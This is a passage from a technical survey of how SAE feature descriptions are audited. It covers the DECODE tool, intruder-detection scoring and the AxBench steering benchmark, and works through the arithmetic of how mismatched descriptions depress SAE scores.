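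Earlier blinded studies mostly compared SAE designs. For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters saw 342 randomly sampled features in random order, usually without knowing which SAE each came from. For *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters saw passages from the whole range of activation. In both studies, raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a feature was interpretable and wrote their own explanation where they could, so the results don't provide an error rate for automated descriptions.

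### A few judgments spread over 16,384 features

DECODE, a visual tool that Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, is meant to help experts judge descriptions more efficiently. It covers all 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, it shows an expert passages that activate it at all levels, descriptions by three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), and three automated scores for each description. It also groups the phrases on which the explainers agree.

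The expert sorts features into five categories in three stages. The expert first compares pairs of features with similar directions, then checks whether the descriptions fit, and finally identifies what went wrong if they don't. The categories are diagnoses, and nobody writes a corrected description. In the table, the first number is the count of features an expert categorized by hand, and the second is the total after a classifier labelled the rest.

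| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 26 / 57 | 16 / 18 | 14 / 42 |
| Well-Explained | The descriptions capture what the passages share | 41 / 8,403 | 40 / 7,567 | 61 / 7,319 |
| Missed Syntax | The descriptions omit a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word | 3 / 70 | 6 / 1,187 | 4 / 820 |
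| Missed Context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 2 / 731 | 3 / 243 | 2 / 590 |
| Noisy Activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | 16 / 7,123 | 20 / 7,369 | 25 / 7,613 |

The three experts had one to three years of experience in interpretability research. After a 30-minute tutorial, each spent about two hours on the task and gave 138 to 168 labels, including intermediate ones. They assigned final categories by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features, respectively. The tool first showed them typical features, then ones for which the classifier's prediction was uncertain, and finally ones for which several classifiers gave different predictions. Choosing features this way saves the experts time, but it means the features they labelled are not a random sample.

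To check the labels, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled these features separately, without seeing the experts' labels. The researcher then read the model's reasons and chose the final labels. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, roughly twice as long as the experts had spent on each label. Kim and colleagues say the set reflects one researcher's reading of the categories and is not independent ground truth.

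They measured agreement with the reference set by macro-F1. For each category $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of features with that label that belong there according to the reference set, and recall $R_c$ is the share of features belonging there that have the label. Macro-F1 averages the harmonic means of the two:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5}\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}.$$

Macro-F1 counts each category equally, however small. Only 16 of the 233 features belong to Missed Syntax and 11 to Missed Context, so a classifier that never assigned either label could still have high accuracy, but its macro-F1 would be low.

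| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores with fixed thresholds, no expert | 0.36 |
| One expert, manual labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, propagated labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| One expert, manual and propagated labels together | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |

The experts' judgments agreed fairly well with the reference set, but the classifier's extension of them did not. One reason is that the classifier is never given the passages or the descriptions. In the second and third stages, it uses 11 numbers per feature, such as the automated scores, the agreement among explainers and statistics about the activations. These numbers can be similar for a description that omits a word ending and one that omits a topic. The extension also depends heavily on a few decisions. The classifier extended Expert 1's three examples of Missed Syntax to 70 features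 and Expert 2's six to 1,187.

The propagated labels may be more accurate for ordinary features, because the tool had selected many of the features in the reference set for being difficult. Measuring this would require a random sample of the features that no expert had looked at. Until then, the finding that about half the features are Well-Explained is not a reliable estimate of how many have good descriptions.

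Most of the large apparent gain from combining experts comes from how the test works. The reference set contains only features that at least one of the three experts had labelled by hand, so pooling their labels replaces every propagated label in the test with a manual one. This produced a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions. Majority voting, which applied to the 33 features with more than one manual label, added nine. The group's score of 0.62 is about the same as the score for each expert's manual labels, and it gives no information about the other 16,151 features.

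The experts were better than the automated scores at catching noisy features. With thresholds alone, the system correctly labelled 10% of the noisy features and called 58% of them Well-Explained. The labels from the experts' sessions were correct for 67% to 87% of the noisy features, but for only 55% to 75% of the Well-Explained ones, compared with 84% for the thresholds. Experts differed from one another mainly in how strictly they separated noisy features from Well-Explained ones. Their kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, and any two experts had only 16 to 25 hand-categorised features in common.

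### Scoring features without descriptions

A description can score low because it is poor or because the feature has no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tests features without using descriptions. It counts a feature as interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't.

Their main test is intruder detection. The rater sees five short passages with some tokens marked. Four of them activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The rater has to find the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

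Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They averaged 64%, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. On a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five trials each, the correlation between two people's scores was 0.87. Claude mostly scored lower than the humans, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that models don't rely on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

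Among the other automated scores, fuzzing, which depends on a description, had a correlation of 0.77 with human intruder detection. A test that uses a small model to measure whether the passages on which a feature fires resemble one another reached 0.78, while detection reached only 0.48. Bad descriptions can't fully explain detection's lower correlation, because they should lower fuzzing scores as well. Part of the difference is probably that fuzzing and the intruder test mark tokens in the passages, whereas detection doesn't.

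An auditor could use the intruder test to find the source of a failure. If people easily find the intruder but the description scores badly, the description probably needs rewriting. But a good intruder score doesn't show that a description is accurate. A rater can pick out a passage about gardening placed among four that contain "don't stop" even if the published description is wrong.

The results give another reason to distrust DECODE's totals, which put 43% to 46% of features in Noisy Activation. Experts put 18% to 24% of the features they categorised by hand in that category, which is closer to the one in seven that people found hard to interpret in SmolLM2. The comparison is rough because the models and criteria differ.

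### One author and three model runs

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) audited feature descriptions from the figures in their own paper, *Sparse Readout Prism*. They trained an SAE on a model's unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so a feature's examples are tokens rather than passages. A language model drafted the descriptions from the top tokens. One author then checked 99 of them for whether each fitted the tokens and whether the feature's contribution supported the figure's point.

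The author rated 85 descriptions as readable. The other 14 were for features of token form, such as capital letters or leading spaces. Only 66 were "on-target", meaning that the tokens were relevant and the feature pushed the model's score in the right direction, so at least 19 readable descriptions did not support the figure's interpretation.

As a second check, the researchers had gpt-5.6-sol classify each feature three times as coherent, mixed or token form. They gave the model the feature's top 20 tokens, but not the author's ratings, the claims in the figures or the feature's contributions. The three runs all agreed on 93.4% of the 91 distinct features, and their majority vote matched the author's rating on 81.8% of the 99 appearances in the figures. When the majority vote differed from the author's rating, it was usually "coherent".

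The 93.4% figure mostly measures how repeatable one model's answers are, since the runs used the same prompt and the same order. Agreement with the author is more informative, but the model only classified features and did not judge how the descriptions were worded. The 99 descriptions also came from figures, so the two-thirds share that was on target can't be generalized to the whole dictionary.

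### What each kind of rater catches

The auditor, who also made the figures, could judge whether a description was relevant to a claim. In an example about a jury, a feature with the top tokens "happy" and "happily" slightly raised the score for "guilty". The tokens form a clear group, so a model that sees only them could reasonably call the feature coherent. The auditor left it out of the on-target count because positive emotion has little to do with legal guilt. However, the auditor knew what the figure was meant to show, so the rating was not blind.

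Experts comparing features side by side found problems that nobody could see in a single description. In DECODE, one feature fired on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and a similar one fired only on "state". Both descriptions were accurate, but the experts had to compare the features to see that the first covered words beginning with "sta" except "state". That arbitrary exception could mislead anyone using the feature as a detector.

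But experts can be influenced by what they read first. One of the three looked at the explainers' shared phrases before the passages. For one feature the phrase was "missing". The expert found few matches and rejected the descriptions, but accepted them after noticing wordings such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other decisions in this way, while the two who read the passages first did not. One person's habits are weak evidence, but showing the passages first takes no extra work. Another expert found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

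Models are good substitutes for people on narrow tasks. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the usual procedure of describing features and predicting activations on 30 features of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. The model can save much human work, but this agreement also suggests that people may miss what the model misses when both have the same evidence.

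### Raters who see the same examples as the explainer

A rater who sees twenty passages containing "don't stop" and the description "the word stop" may well accept it, just as the explainer did. DECODE only partly avoids this problem, because its passages come from all levels of activation but all of them activate the feature. An expert who notices that "don't" or "won't" always comes first could choose Missed Syntax or Missed Context, but sees no passage about a bus stop that would draw attention to the pattern. The only evidence about text that doesn't activate the feature comes from the automated scores, which use random passages. One expert asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the feature activates, which would settle such cases.

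An audit that uses one collection of text could have excellent agreement among raters and still approve a description that fails on other collections. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied an early Google language model. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's strongest examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets, and they disagreed about only two of the neuron sets. But the patterns changed with the source of the text. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels showed people pulling objects from pockets and briefcases. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

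The remedy that Oikarinen and colleagues propose for image models is to stop asking raters whether a description fits a set of top examples, which measures only recall. Raters instead see images from the whole range of activations and mark the ones that show the described concept. They don't need to know where the neuron fires, because the researchers can measure that. The quality of the description is the correlation between the two:

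$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,a_i\,c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of images that raters see, $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ is the raters' verdict on that image. Both $a_i$ and $c_i$ are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Random sampling would rarely find a rare concept, so the researchers draw more images on which the neuron is active or a model that takes little compute predicts the concept. The weight $w_i = p_i/q_i$ corrects for this, where $p_i$ is the chance of drawing the image at random and $q_i$ is the chance with which the researchers drew it. This gave the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the ratings. If the method were applied to text, raters would mark passages containing "stop", and the many on which the feature stays at zero would lower the score.

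In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final version of the study, three raters judged 180 images for each description, at a cost of about $2.20. The researchers combined the raters' answers with predictions from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text. The best description method had an average correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.15 for the next best. But that method also uses SigLIP, and when SigLIP's predictions were left out of the scoring, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.10. Combining human and model judgments can therefore bring back some of the circularity that an audit is meant to remove.

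But relying on people alone is expensive. In the researchers' test, SigLIP by itself was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description, and human ratings alone were the best option only above 1,000 ratings per description. Those figures apply to clear visual concepts that SigLIP recognises well. The researchers also warn that non-expert raters may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge.

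## AxBench, a benchmark generated from feature descriptions

AxBench provides some evidence of how wrong feature descriptions affect the tools that researchers build on them, because Wu and colleagues generated the whole benchmark from descriptions. An audit can estimate how many descriptions are wrong, but it does not measure these effects. Their main result was that SAEs perform worse than simple baselines, both at detecting concepts in text and at steering. Faulty descriptions probably account for part of that gap, and the published averages give a rough idea of how much.

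### From a description to labelled text

In November 2024 Wu and colleagues scraped Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini had written most of them. Wu and colleagues then sampled 500 descriptions for each of these four layers to make the Concept500 dataset.

One description for layer 20 of the 9B model is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". It becomes a set of labelled texts in four steps:

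1. GPT-4o mini decides whether the concept belongs to text, code or mathematics. This one is presumably text.
2. GPT-4o mini answers 72 instructions from that genre and works the concept into each answer. Asked why some people choose private schools, it might describe a child's happy afternoons in the drama club. The prompt tells it to avoid copying words from the description and to include the concept even if the answer becomes less coherent. These answers are the positive examples.
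3. Gemma, the model that the researchers plan to steer, answers other instructions in its normal way. These answers are the negatives, and all the concepts share them.
4. For the test set only, GPT-4o mini lists up to ten words related to the concept, looks for unrelated second meanings, and writes answers that use a word in its second meaning. If "treat" is on the list, an answer about how to treat a burn could serve as a hard negative.

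Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts. The training texts cost less than one cent per concept.

None of these steps runs the SAE feature on the texts, so what counts as a positive depends only on how GPT-4o mini interprets the description. The hard negatives cannot reveal an overly broad description like "the word stop", because GPT-4o mini bases them on other meanings of the description's words, not on texts where the feature's activation is zero.

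The procedure also lets a detector improve its score without recognizing the concept. GPT-4o mini writes the positives and Gemma writes the ordinary negatives, so a detector can use differences in the two models' styles to tell them apart. Only the hard negatives reduce this advantage, because GPT-4o mini writes them too.

### The methods and their scores

Most of the methods in AxBench produce a direction $w$ in the space of activations, and they differ in where it comes from:

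- Difference in means (DiffMean) subtracts the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive ones, $w = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$.
- The probe is a linear classifier that learns to separate tokens in positive texts from tokens in negative ones.
- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both tasks. Training looks for a direction that makes the positive answers more probable when added to the activations, and that responds to only a few tokens.
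- The SAE method uses the feature to which the description belongs, with its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ for detection and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for steering.
- SAE-A ignores the published pairing. It computes every feature's AUROC on the training texts and takes the feature with the highest.

For detection, each method scores every token, and the researchers combine these into one score per text and compute AUROC. (Their methods section takes the highest token score, while their results section describes an average.)

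AxBench tests steering by adding $\alpha w$ to the activations while Gemma answers everyday instructions. For each concept, it tries 14 strengths on five instructions and tests the best one on five others. GPT-4o mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the steering score $S$ is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Wang and colleagues later adopted this score for their 90 SAEs.

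The judge's question about the concept contains the description, so the words that produced the training texts also set the standard for steering.

In one example, the instruction was to explain natural selection. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini wrote a prompt from the "enjoyable experiences" description, and Gemma's answer compared nature to a master artist working on a sculpture. The judge gave it 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two scores, so $S = 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. When the researchers amplified the SAE feature instead, Gemma wrote "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the participants' enthusiasm, as if reporting on a well-attended event. The feature may promote write-ups of successful events, which would make its description too broad. One answer is weak evidence for this, but a judge that sees only the description cannot credit an effect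 that the description leaves out.

The table gives averages over the four sites.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |

### An error that costs only the SAE

Shuffling the 500 descriptions at a site, so that each feature had another feature's description, would not change the list of concepts, the texts or the judge's questions. DiffMean, the probe, ReFT-r1 and prompting would keep their average scores, because none of them uses the feature. SAE-A would keep its average too, because it searches the whole dictionary for each concept. Only the SAE method would score lower, and its detection score would drop to about 0.5.

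Let $d$ be a description, $i$ the feature it belongs to, and $Q(w, d)$ the score of direction $w$ on the test made from $d$. DiffMean scores $Q(w(d), d)$, where $w(d)$ is the direction it learns from the same description used in the test. The SAE scores $Q(w_i, d)$, where $w_i$ is its direction for feature $i$, and this score is high only if the description fits the feature. A supervised method learns what the description says equally well even if the description is wrong about the feature.

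Wu and colleagues tested how well a direction can be generated from a description alone. They trained Gemma 2 2B to turn a description into a ReFT-r1 direction, then tested it on the Concept500 descriptions, which they had left out of training. The generated directions had an AUROC of 0.945 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 0.965 at layer 20 of the 9B model, while the SAE features those descriptions came from scored 0.755 and 0.631. The generator had no access to the features or to any training texts for these concepts.

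A vague description probably lowers every method's score, whereas one that doesn't match its feature lowers only the SAE's. For example, a small tuning set that overlaps with Concept500 includes "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", which fits almost any text. GPT-4o mini can't write clear positive examples for such a concept, and a judge can't rate it consistently.

Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on the question it is used to answer. The SAE row reasonably predicts the results of searching Neuronpedia for a concept and using the feature it returns, because that feature is subject to the same mismatches. The comparison is harder to interpret as a test of whether SAEs find useful directions, because the scores depend on the quality of both the directions and their descriptions.

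Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions lean towards single tokens and miss concepts that are more abstract, and that the SAE's poor performance is "at least partially a reflection of the limitations of auto-interpretability". They suggest repeating the benchmark as descriptions improve. The abstract of the conference version has no such caveat and calls SAEs "not competitive" on both tasks.

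### Choosing the feature from the training texts

SAE-A helps show the effect of the pairing because it uses the same dictionary without the published feature descriptions. In detection, it raises the average from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap between the SAE and DiffMean. The dictionaries therefore usually contain a feature that separates the test texts well, but it is often not the one with the matching description.

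Steering did not improve, scoring 0.157 with SAE-A and 0.165 with the SAE. Wu and colleagues conclude that better classification does not directly lead to better steering. The probe's results support this, since it is among the best detectors but steers worse than either SAE method. Descriptions may still affect steering, because SAE-A corrects only the input side of the pairing. It chooses a feature by what makes it fire, and that feature may promote something else in the output.

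The scores are also too low to be informative. An answer with at least 1 on all three ratings gets a harmonic mean of at least 1, and any other answer gets 0. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 16.5% of the SAE's answers scored above 0. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that unsteered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models averaged 0.164, 0.159 and 0.169 on 50 AxBench concepts. The models and the procedure differ from the original, so the match with 0.165 is partly luck. But it suggests that the SAE features, at the strengths chosen for them, barely raised the scores above those of unsteered answers.

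A larger comparison of 23 methods is consistent with this. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists results across languages only for methods that raise Gemma 2 2B's overall score in English by at least 0.1, and neither SAE nor SAE-A is among them. If both methods barely differ from no steering, a gap of 0.008 between them is very weak evidence about the value of a correct description.

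The way Wu and colleagues amplified the features does not seem to explain the low score either. When they fixed a feature's activation at a high value instead of adding its direction, the average fell to 0.088. Recalculating the maximum activation, which sets the scale for steering strength, gave 0.152. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a much larger gain, nearly threefold, from choosing features by their effect on the output.

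### How many pairs might be right

The two detection averages allow a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Suppose that each description is either right or wrong for its feature. Wrong pairs detect the concept no better than chance, at 0.5, and right pairs do as well as the features SAE-A finds, at 0.917. If $p$ is the share of right pairs, then

$$0.917\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.695, \qquad p = \frac{0.195}{0.417} \approx 0.47.$$

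About 47% of the pairs would be right. This is only an illustration, because none of its assumptions holds up well.

The first problem is that many descriptions are partly right. Suppose instead that every description is too broad, so that each feature fires on a share $s$ of the texts that match its description and on none of the negatives. A text on which the feature fires always ranks above a negative, and the remaining positives tie with the negatives at zero. Then

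$$\text{AUROC} = s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2},$$

and an average of 0.695 requires $s = 0.39$. In this version no description is entirely wrong, but the average precision of the descriptions on these texts is 39%. The AUROC alone cannot distinguish the two accounts.

| Site | SAE | SAE-A | Share of right pairs, if all are right or wrong | Share of matching texts that fire, if all are too broad |
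|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.735 | 0.924 | 55% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.755 | 0.911 | 62% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.631 | 0.924 | 31% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.659 | 0.907 | 39% | 32% |
| Average | 0.695 | 0.917 | 47% | 39% |

The last column's estimates for Gemma 2 9B, 26% and 32%, can be compared with a direct measurement. He et al. generated texts from Neuronpedia's default descriptions and found that 21.0% and 27.8% of the texts activated the described feature at two layers of the same model. The texts came from different procedures, and the SAEs may also differ, but the similar results make the second account at least plausible.

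The two reference values are also uncertain. A wrong description is often only slightly wrong, and a feature for successful events would surely detect enjoyable experiences better than chance. If wrong pairs score 0.6 on average, the share of right pairs falls to 30%. But SAE-A picks the best detector out of thousands of features, and a correctly described feature need not be the best. If right pairs score 0.85, the share rises to 56%.

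Another reason to doubt SAE-A's 0.917 is that a baseline that only counts the words in each text, without using the model's activations, reaches 0.914. Wu and colleagues say that this baseline exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. SAE-A selects its features using the same training texts, so some of those features may respond to GPT-4o mini's typical phrasing rather than to the concept. When the researchers added 3,600 negatives, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, the word-count baseline's F1 score fell from about 0.9 to between 0.52 and 0.56, while DiffMean's stayed between 0.71 and 0.79. The SAE's fell to between 0.24 and 0.32. They report no such result for SAE-A, so it is unclear whether its score would hold up as well as DiffMean's or fall as far as the word-count baseline's.

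A feature can miss examples of its concept even when its description is fine, as with the mathematics feature that doesn't activate on algebra. The calculation counts every such miss as a description error. For the 2B model, the researchers also applied SAEs trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned one, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

The 9B descriptions fit worse than the 2B descriptions on either assumption. DiffMean detects the concepts about equally well in both models, so the 9B texts are not much harder. The SAE at layer 20 of the 9B model has 131,000 features, compared with 16,000 for the one at layer 10 of the 2B model. The result fits Gao and colleagues' expectation that larger dictionaries would have more specific features and more descriptions that are too broad. But the models also differ in other ways, so dictionary size may not be the cause.

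### Where the datasets went next

Wu and colleagues also released Concept16K, which has training texts for 15,582 descriptions of features in the 2B model and 16,000 in the 9B model. The features in both sets come from layer 20, and each set has more than 1.1 million texts. This amount of data made it possible to train a single system on thousands of concepts, whereas earlier methods needed a separate direction for each.

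In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network on about 16,000 of the descriptions to produce a steering vector for any description. On descriptions outside the training set, it scored 0.934 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.091 for prompting. They list as a limitation that the concepts come from feature descriptions, which cap the concepts' quality, and suggest collecting concepts from people instead. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) uses the same approach, training on Concept16K and testing on descriptions both in and outside the training set.

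Other groups changed the texts but kept the descriptions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added a concept-free answer to each instruction to create pairs for preference training. It also used 100 descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features to steer Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to rewrite 100 of the descriptions as instructions. The researchers had to discard some answers because the model refused on the grounds that it could not express the concept. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write new pairs for Concept500, with both answers responding to the same instruction. This removes the difference in style between two writers, but a feature with the wrong description is still tested on the wrong concept.

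*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, September 2026) combined Concept16K with a second version that has longer answers and adds descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B features. It used the combined data to train a set of adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, for each of six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. On AxBench, the adapted Gemma 2 2B scored 1.51, compared with 1.05 for prompting. Prompting scored only about 0.7 on the same model in the original AxBench study, so scores from different papers are not comparable even when the benchmark has the same name.

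The mismatch problem does not affect most of this reuse. *MetaSteer* and *HyperSteer* do not use SAE features. They treat a description such as "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" as a request, so it makes no difference whether any feature in Gemma matches it. The mismatch would matter if someone described the concepts as ones the model is known to represent. Jafari and colleagues come close to this when they write of concepts "discovered" in the SAEs, although their method and results do not depend on that claim.

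Scores on "unseen" concepts may overstate how well a method handles new concepts, because features often have similar descriptions. For example, Concept16K includes both "error messages related to system calls and file operations" and "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues". Splitting the data by concept number can still put one in the training set and the other in the test set, so the test concept is new only in its wording.

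The mismatch persists in the SAE baseline. Sun and colleagues reused the original SAE and SAE-A scores, and the leaderboard in Wu and colleagues' code repository still lists both, along with a later entry that uses filtered features and scores 0.508. A reader who looks only at the older rows sees scores labeled as SAE results that reflect both the features and their descriptions.

### Objections to the concept list, and a benchmark without it

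Two papers object to AxBench's list of concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that concepts derived from SAE features are often very fine-grained and are not organised by subject. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) objects that AxBench gives every method the same fixed list, although unsupervised methods each find their own features. It keeps AxBench's approach to scoring but lets each unsupervised method supply its own concepts, and trains DiffMean on those same concepts as a supervised comparison. This is fairer to unsupervised methods, but the concepts still come from descriptions of features, so a wrong description would still favour DiffMean.

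*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) replaced AxBench's list of concepts with six chosen by hand: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each member of a category, such as a sentence about the Great Pyramid that ends with "Egypt". The benchmark keeps AxBench's three ratings and the harmonic mean, and adds a fourth rating for diversity, so a method that makes the model mention only cats scores lower than one that makes it mention many kinds of animal. The researchers chose SAE features by measuring how closely each feature's activity followed the concept in labelled data. *MAxBench* does not use feature descriptions to write the texts, set the judge's criteria or choose features.

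The SAE method compares better with DiffMean and ReFT-r1 there. On Gemma 3 1B, with AxBench's original three ratings, the SAE method averaged 0.43, DiffMean with a single direction 0.41 and ReFT-r1 0.24. In AxBench the order was reversed, with ReFT-r1 far ahead. Removing the descriptions may have contributed, but much else changed too. The SAE method could combine up to 16 features, and the researchers blended a sampled point into the activations, where Wu and colleagues had added a fixed direction. The scores also varied widely between concepts and data splits. Methods that allow for several dimensions and start from the concept's average activation scored much higher than all three, at 1.1 to 1.2.

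## AxBench run again with other features and other descriptions

An SAE feature can get a low steering score on AxBench because its description is wrong, because amplifying it has little effect on the text, or because the benchmark picks a poor steering strength or rates the answers too harshly. The original average scores cannot separate these causes. Three later studies changed the features, the descriptions or the procedure and got higher scores. Their results help in investigating the cause, but none of the studies changed only the descriptions.

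### Input scores and output scores

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that SAEs did badly on AxBench partly because the benchmark had no principled way of selecting features. To select features, they first apply the model's last step to each feature's decoder column, as VocabProj does. They keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits, a list they call $\ell$, and take it to describe the feature's role.

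The input score measures how far this list overlaps with what makes the feature fire:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

Here $T$ holds the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly in 20 to 100 passages from Neuronpedia.

For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once with the feature amplified and once without. The amplification is strong, at ten times the highest activation of any feature on the prompt. The researchers then find the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest in the model's prediction of the next word. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

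$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{plain}}.$$

Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 100th has a rank factor of 0.9996. In practice, the output score is the rise in probability of the highest-ranked token. To reach a threshold of 0.1, one of the 20 tokens must gain about ten percentage points. A feature that makes text more cheerful by slightly raising the probability of hundreds of words would score near zero, even if its description, "positive sentiments", were entirely correct.

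Two examples show how the input and output scores can differ. One feature at layer 8 fires on "primary", has "primary" at the top of its list and gets an input score of 0.82. Its output score is almost zero, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it turns "She saw a" into a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. An input score of 0 means that the feature fires most strongly on tokens outside its list, so an explainer given only the firing passages might never mention hair.

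A few features score high on both measures, but their descriptions can mislead in another way. One feature fires on "contact" and has that word at the top of its projected list, but the steered text is full of "lenses". "Contact" would describe the feature's input well but give a poor idea of what the model writes.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High input scores were common in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. The two 9B layers in AxBench are layer 20, at the end of the first half, and layer 31, in the last third.

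### How much of the gain came from the filter

The researchers then steered instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with the 1,000 pairs of features and descriptions that Concept500 has for these layers. They averaged the scores over all pairs, then over only those whose output score reached a threshold. The table shows their results beside those of Wu and colleagues. LoRA, one of the original supervised methods, trains a small set of extra weights for each concept.

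| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
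| Prompting, original AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a nearly threefold improvement over the original. Averaged over layers 20 and 31, the score rose from 0.166 to 0.508, which is also the score of the filtered entry on the AxBench leaderboard. But the rerun without a filter averaged 0.340, so about half the gain came from other changes in procedure. The filter accounts for 71% of the gain at layer 20 but only 25% at layer 31.

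Several parts of the procedure had changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge. The instructions matched the genre of each concept, so a mathematical concept came with mathematics problems. The strengths went up to 100, and for each feature the researchers chose the one with the best ratio of "generation success" to perplexity, without using the judge. Generation success counts how often tokens from $\ell$ appear in the text, and perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model. The researchers suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher unfiltered scores.

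The averaging is another likely reason. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five test answers first and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose all five answers are fluent, one contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and four follow the instruction but lack the concept. Every answer scores 0 under AxBench's rule. Under the other rule, the average ratings are 0.4 for concept, 1.6 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and the score is

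$$\frac{3}{1/0.4 + 1/1.6 + 1/2} \approx 0.83.$$

Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it. The original ReFT-r1 and LoRA scores did not have this advantage, so they are a poor comparison for the new SAE scores. At layer 31, the SAE's score was nearly as high as ReFT-r1's before the filter removed any features.

The filter also removes concepts from the test. If 100 features fall below the threshold, their 100 descriptions disappear with them, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and LoRA still cover all 500. The table puts a limit on how many pairs can have survived. No score is negative, so if a share $c$ of the pairs survived and the filter reused the same scores,

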